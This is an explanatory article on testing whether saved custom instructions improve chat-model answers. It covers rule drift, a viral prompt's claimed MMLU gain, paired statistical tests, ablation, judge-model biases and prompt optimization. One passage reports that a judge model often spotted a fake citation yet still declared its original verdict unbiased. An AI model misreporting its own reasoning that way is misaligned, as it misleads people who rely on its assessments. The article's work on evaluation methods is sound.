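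The averages probably overstate the problem for saved instructions. When a conversation became too long for a model, Canaverde and colleagues used a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest text. Some models may therefore have stopped receiving the rule. Chat products resend custom instructions with every message, so those should stay in the text the model reads. Gemini can read much longer conversations, so its results are a better guide to how much a rule's effect weakens while the model still receives it.

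When a new rule replaced the old one partway through a conversation, accuracy returned to about its starting level, then often fell faster than before. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a rule that the user has just stated.

Earlier experiments also found that reminders help. In a 2024 test described by Kutomanov, users gave three models up to six rules over 20 turns, and repeating all the rules at the end of the text raised the share obeyed by an average of 22.3 percentage points. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that reminders reduced drift and that drift can level off.

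The rule's position may explain why. Products that resend custom instructions usually put them near the start of the text, so each new exchange moves them further from the latest question. That would fit the drift Li and colleagues observed, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes as significant within eight rounds. When a rule matters for a particular answer, repeating it in the latest message is safer than relying on the saved copy.

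## How can an instruction set be tested, and what has not been measured?

Denis Sergeevitch's ChatGPT instructions combine an expert role with a penalty for wrong answers. According to the project's GitHub README, they raised GPT-4o's success rate on MMLU by about 7%. Sergeevitch spent about $200 running the full benchmark. The project went online in November 2024 and had 820 stars within a month, and SourcePulse lists the 7% among the project's highlights.

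In this set, the user tells the model to begin its first reply by introducing itself as a world-famous expert in the topic, then to give a one-line summary (a "TL;DR") and a detailed answer. The user also tells it to think step by step and not to hallucinate, promises a $1,000,000 tip for the best reply, and claims to have no fingers so that the model will write out programs in full.

### What could explain the 7%?

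Luck in the choice of questions can't explain it. The standard error of a test score, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. It is largest when p is 50%, and with MMLU's 14,042 questions it is then 0.42 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.60 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.2 points. Sergeevitch doesn't say whether the 7% means percentage points. If it means a relative rise, for example from 80% to 85.6%, the gain is still more than four times too large to be chance.

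A more serious problem is that the README doesn't give the baseline prompt, so we can't tell whether it also told GPT-4o to reason. In the two experiments by Kumar and Dobariya described earlier, GPT-4o scored 81.3% on 570 MMLU questions with a neutral prompt and 87.8% when a neutral prompt also told it to write out its reasoning, a gain of 6.5 points without an expert persona, a tip or a threat. If Sergeevitch's baseline asked only for a letter, the request for step-by-step thinking could account for nearly all of the improvement.

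The summary comes before the steps, which complicates this explanation. If GPT-4o named its choice in the summary, the reasoning came too late to help, as in the example of Eliza's wages. But the scoring program may instead have read a letter from the end of the reply. It may also have failed to read some of the baseline answers. In Kassis's experiment, failed requests alone would have put a long profile 17.6 points ahead.

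Even if the comparison was fair, we can't tell which lines affected the result, because Sergeevitch reports one result for the whole set. MMLU also can't test several of the lines. The rule against placeholders matters when someone asks for a program, and a summary helps someone reading a long answer, but neither has much to do with picking one of four options.

### What users notice

Most people judge their instructions by reading the answers. One LessWrong contributor had built up a long set of instructions, partly in response to particular mistakes. The contributor kept asking Claude to criticize the set until Claude had no more objections, but wasn't sure whether the final praise was a good sign. The contributor also admitted to never having systematically compared answers with and without the instructions.

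Some users did notice harm. One found that an instruction set made no visible difference to ChatGPT but led Claude to add forced criticism to plainly true claims. When this user asked for the biblical story of Balaam, Claude added that the talking donkey "tests credulity from a rationalist perspective", but did not question the angel or the curses. Ozzie Gooen, who lists his equipment in his instructions, reports that Claude sometimes mentions it for no reason, for instance by suggesting that he write something down using his Glove80 keyboard.

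In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Gwern Branwen describes a blogger who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't manage simple copyediting. Branwen doubted this, investigated, and found that the blogger had pasted an old ChatGPT prompt into Claude, which made it say almost nothing. The blogger had blamed the model for the effect of the instructions, which is an easy mistake to make without ever trying the model with them turned off.

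Such reports are poor evidence about accuracy, since people remember striking answers and rarely see what the model would have written otherwise. They are better at revealing side effects that a benchmark can miss, such as overly short answers, because a model that writes almost nothing can still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test like MMLU.

Branwen later had Gemini, GPT-5 Pro and Claude help write new prompts and checked them with a short story about an aunt who becomes Ming the Merciless. Branwen concluded that the prompts "don't not seem to work" and wished for a better benchmark that could at least rule out harm.

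### A test that a user can run

A user can learn more from a modest test on personal questions than from someone else's MMLU score:

1. Collect real questions from past chats, including some that the set was not written for, such as recipes if it assigns a physicist persona. Write down what a good answer needs before seeing any answers.
2. Put each question to the same model with the set and without it. Use a new chat each time and switch off memory, which could otherwise bring saved preferences into the baseline.
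3. Repeat each question several times under both conditions. Basil and colleagues collected 25 answers per question and prompt, but five is more realistic for one person.
4. Shuffle the answers and score them without knowing which condition produced them.
5. Compare the scores question by question.
6. If the set helps, remove one line at a time and run the test again. This is called ablation.
7. Add a control for length, in which the only instruction is to write about as many words as the set's answers contain. If this does as well as the full set, the extra length probably explains the gain.

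Before blind scoring of a set like Sergeevitch's, the user or a simple program has to delete openings such as "I'll answer as a world-famous expert", because they show which answers used the set. Headings and summaries can also identify an answer, but deleting them would hide part of what the set is meant to improve. It therefore makes sense to score correctness on the plain text and ease of reading on the formatted version.

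### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose a user tests 300 questions, with one answer per condition, and marks each answer right or wrong. These results are invented:

| | Right with the set | Wrong with the set |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 230 | 10 |
| **Wrong without it** | 20 | 40 |

The score rises from 240 to 250, or from 80% to 83.3%. For 270 of the questions, the set made no difference to the mark. McNemar's test therefore looks only at the other 30, of which 20 improved and 10 got worse. If the set had no real effect, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates

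(20 − 10)² / (20 + 10) = 100 / 30 = 3.3

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. At the usual 5% level, a result of 3.3 therefore isn't quite enough to show that the set helps, but it doesn't show that the set is useless either. If the user doubled the number of questions and the proportions stayed the same, 40 would improve and 20 would get worse, and the result would be 6.7.

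Pairing the answers makes the test much more sensitive. If the user had asked 300 questions with the instruction set and 300 different ones without it, scores of 83.3% and 80% would give only about 1.1 on the same scale. Even with pairing, a test with very few questions can detect only large effects. If ten of 30 answers change, at least nine must improve to pass the threshold.

The 30 changes could also come from the model's own randomness. Imagine that the model has an even chance of answering 60 of the questions correctly and always gets the same result on the rest. Two runs with exactly the same prompt would then disagree on about 30 questions. Repeated runs reduce this noise. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, express it as a formula. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the user averages M answers, the variance of that average is

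p(1 − p) / M

For p = 0.5, the standard deviation falls from 50 points with one answer to 22 points with five.

Five answers to each of 300 questions don't count as 1,500 questions, however, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. With repeated runs, the user should average the answers to each question, subtract the baseline average and work with the 300 differences. If d is their mean and s their standard deviation, the test is

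t = d / (s / √300)

and a value above about 1.96 or below −1.96 passes the 5% level.

Programming agents such as Claude Code can load a file of a project's conventions and warnings at the start of every session, which is a developer's version of custom instructions. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested such files with a paired design, in which two agents worked on real programming tasks with and without them, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 45 attempts without the file and 25 with it. GPT-5.5 passed 30 of 51 without it and 29 with it.

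With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a useful gain. In Khatri's simulations, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect required about 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri recommends adding tasks rather than repeats. But with 17 tasks, increasing repeats from three to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, so repeats are worthwhile when suitable tasks are scarce.

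Khatri also inspected attempts that had nearly passed and found that the agents lacked programming skill, not information that the file could supply. A warning about slow tests did seem to help. In a project whose file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 23% sooner. This result rests on five tasks and could be chance, but it is plausible that the warning helped, because Claude could not easily have known how long the tests took.

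### Removing one line at a time

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example of ablation. The researchers split a prompt for an arithmetic puzzle into three parts: the size of the puzzle and the workers' speeds, a request to convert the units, and an instruction to report a smaller number than the model calculated. With the full prompt, the model gave the correct answer, 1, in all five attempts, so it had ignored the last instruction. Removing that instruction changed none of the five answers, and removing the puzzle's details changed one. Without the request to convert units, the model usually answered 60 and once answered 30.

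The model answered 30 because it followed the instruction to report a smaller number. A line that has no effect in the full prompt can therefore start to matter once another line is removed, so a user who deletes several apparently useless lines at once should test the shorter set again.

Ablation can also make useful lines look less important than they are. *PRIME* (2026) tested a prompt for algorithmic problems on models of three sizes.

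| Prompt | 8B model | 30B model | 120B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 83.8% | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Without worked examples | 72.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Without the list of constraints | 65.4% | 85.2% | 91.8% |
| Without the checking procedure | 58.9% | 78.6% | 88.3% |
| Without any of the additions | 24.3% | 45.2% | 57.8% |

For the largest model, the three single removals lowered the score by 2.3, 4.6 and 8.1 points, a total of 15.0, while removing all the additions lowered it by 38.6. Unless some other part of the prompt was responsible, the parts must have compensated for each other's absence, so that the model could do without any one of them. Testing every combination would reveal this, as Jadhav and colleagues did with formats, roles and urgency, but a set of ten lines has 1,024 combinations. Removing related lines as a group, such as everything about tone, takes fewer tests.

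Each removal is also another chance for a false alarm. If none of ten lines has any effect, the chance that at least one passes the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Dividing the 5% by the number of lines corrects for this. With ten lines, the McNemar statistic would then have to exceed 7.9 instead of 3.84.

### Using a model as the judge

Scoring hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so many testers use an LLM judge. This is risky when testing an instruction set, because the set's most visible effects, such as changes in length, headings and tone, may sway the judge even when the content is the same.

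In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured this with pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, both answers had the same content but only one used Markdown formatting. The table shows how often each judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus how often it chose the other. Zero means no preference, and +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

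| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

People may also like Markdown because it is easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it for 53% of the same pairs, while four other model judges chose it for 73% to 97%.

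The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). The results may differ because Soumik's pairs differed in little besides length, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs of answers, which usually differ in quality too. But Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, compared twelve judges with people on 2,205 pairs of ordinary answers in seven languages, and ten of the judges favoured longer answers more often than the people did.

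For an instruction set that barely changes quality, Soumik's pairs are probably the better guide, since a judge will often see two answers with similar content. But newer judges may have the opposite bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers padded the better of two answers, all five judges turned against it more often than chance would explain, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. A verbose expert persona could therefore raise an answer's score with an older judge but lower it with a newer one.

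Another bias, sensitivity to the order of the two answers, has mostly disappeared in the newer judges. Swapping the order changed at most 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. But rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed verdicts about as much as it had with the older judges, although Lukassen and colleagues warn that the rewriting may also have made answers less clear.

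An expert manner can mislead a judge too. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. Claude chose the correct answer 97.6% of the time when it was plain text and the wrong one had professional formatting. So formatting may decide between answers of nearly equal quality but count for little against a clear mistake. But Claude chose the correct answer only 78.8% of the time when the wrong one had invented citations and scholarly jargon, the kind of material an expert role often adds.

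Warning Claude about this bias beforehand raised the figure to 90.6%. Asking it to review its verdict afterwards raised the figure only to 84.4%, because Claude often recognized that the citation was fake but still called its original verdict unbiased. Asking a judge for reasons is not a reliable safeguard either, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that fitted their verdict even when people disagreed with the verdict.

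A judge's consistency doesn't show that it is fair. In the experiment by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated its verdicts but clearly favoured answers in one position over the other. A tester should therefore have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. It also helps to remove formatting, choose a judge from a different company, and score a sample by hand. If the person and the judge disagree mainly when one answer is longer, the judge's total is not very reliable.

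### Letting a program write the instructions

A developer can use a program to search for an instruction set instead of writing one by hand, a method called automatic prompt optimization. A model proposes several system prompts, a second model answers practice questions with each, and a program scores the answers. The search keeps or builds on the highest-scoring prompts and repeats the process. Researchers then test the final prompt on new questions, because a prompt can do well on the practice questions by containing hints about them.

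Gao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One method, GEPA, raised the model's score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise rules, from 35.0% to 39.1%, or about 12 more correct answers out of 294. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the score hardly changed, going from 47.0% to 46.9%.

Gao and colleagues trace the difference to the variance described above. On the rule-following tasks, the choice of prompt affected the score more than the model's randomness did. On the maths problems, randomness had the larger effect, which made it hard to tell good prompts from lucky ones. Different prompts also worked best on different problems, so averaging over many problems cancelled out the differences between prompts. The same can happen in a user's test. An instruction set that helps with letters but harms programming may seem to do nothing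 overall, so it helps to look at each kind of question separately.

Their own method, p1, first picks the few practice questions where the choice of prompt makes the most difference. Using only two problems from AIME 2024, it found a prompt that raised the score on AIME 2025 to 54.0% and on AIME 2026 from 54.4% to 62.2%. A second pair of problems produced smaller gains, and using a single problem sometimes lowered the score. On IFBench, p1 worked less well than GEPA. The best maths prompt is an instruction to think aloud in plain text, without bullet points, and to include doubts and dead ends. This advice on how to work probably gave the model more room to reason.

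Optimization needs questions that a program can score, and Gao and colleagues allowed up to three days on four high-end processors for each run. A user can do a smaller version without that equipment by writing three or four candidate instruction sets, choosing the one that does best on half of the questions, and checking it on the other half. Its score on the first half will be too high because it was chosen partly for its luck on those questions.

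### What nobody seems to have measured

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a chat model of late 2026 real users' complete instruction sets and scores the quality of its answers with and without them. Companies may have run such tests privately. The published experiments each cover part of the question.

In *Offscript*, Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025) gave GPT-5 Chat 65 sets of custom instructions that people had shared on Reddit, using each set as a system prompt. A second model, GPT-5 mini, talked with it and looked for broken rules. GPT-5 mini flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the sets, but two human experts both confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations. At least one expert saw a violation in 48.1% of them.

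Instruction sets that called for different behavior under different conditions often failed. One user wanted brief replies to questions in brackets and full replies to all others, but GPT-5 Chat sometimes gave full replies to both. Other violations were hardly faults. When one set specified short answers but the testing model requested three paragraphs, GPT-5 Chat wrote three paragraphs, as most users would want. Clark and colleagues measured only whether the model followed the instructions, so their results don't show whether the sets made answers better.

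Tests of quality have used standing text other than a chat user's personal instructions. Kassis tested a company's profiles for Gemini 3.8 Flash on short-answer science questions. Khatri tested files that guide programming agents, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested such files with four agents. In the 2026 study, files written by human developers improved results slightly and files written by language models worsened them slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. The agents generally followed the instructions, but every kind of file increased the cost and the number of steps. Personal instructions for a chat model may well have different effects, because they mostly concern how answers read.

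We also know little about how the answers affect the people who use them, because existing studies mostly record what people prefer or perceive. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), answers that took account of a user's profile won 62.8% of comparisons for expressive users but only 39.5% for users who seldom gave feedback. In *A Prompt-Engineering Approach to Develop Scalable, Flexible, and Real-Time Hybrid Micro-Level Personalization* (2026), evaluators rated a teaching assistant's answers under different personal settings and noticed differences in complexity and level of abstraction, but these differences don't show that students learned more.

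*Tailored to you* (2026) uses a more informative design, in which people talk with a chatbot over several days, with or without an instruction in its system prompt to adapt to them. This tests the use of personal information, but not expert roles or formatting rules. No published study seems to have followed people with and without a complete set of saved instructions to see whether those who had one learned more, made better decisions or caught more of the model's mistakes.

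The third gap is calibration. A model is well calibrated if the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many people include a request for confidence percentages in their custom instructions, but there seems to be no published test of whether current chat models given such a set of instructions produce well-calibrated percentages. One LessWrong user suspects that instructions against flattery push Claude into an "edgy" manner that makes it less well calibrated, but this is only an impression.

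A user can check this with the Brier score. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The average over all claims is the score, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to ten claims and seven are true. Its score is

(7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25

If the model had given 70% each time, its score would have been 0.21. Ten claims are far too few to judge a model by, but a user who records a few hundred, with and without the request for percentages, could find out whether the request makes the percentages more accurate or only adds them to the answers.
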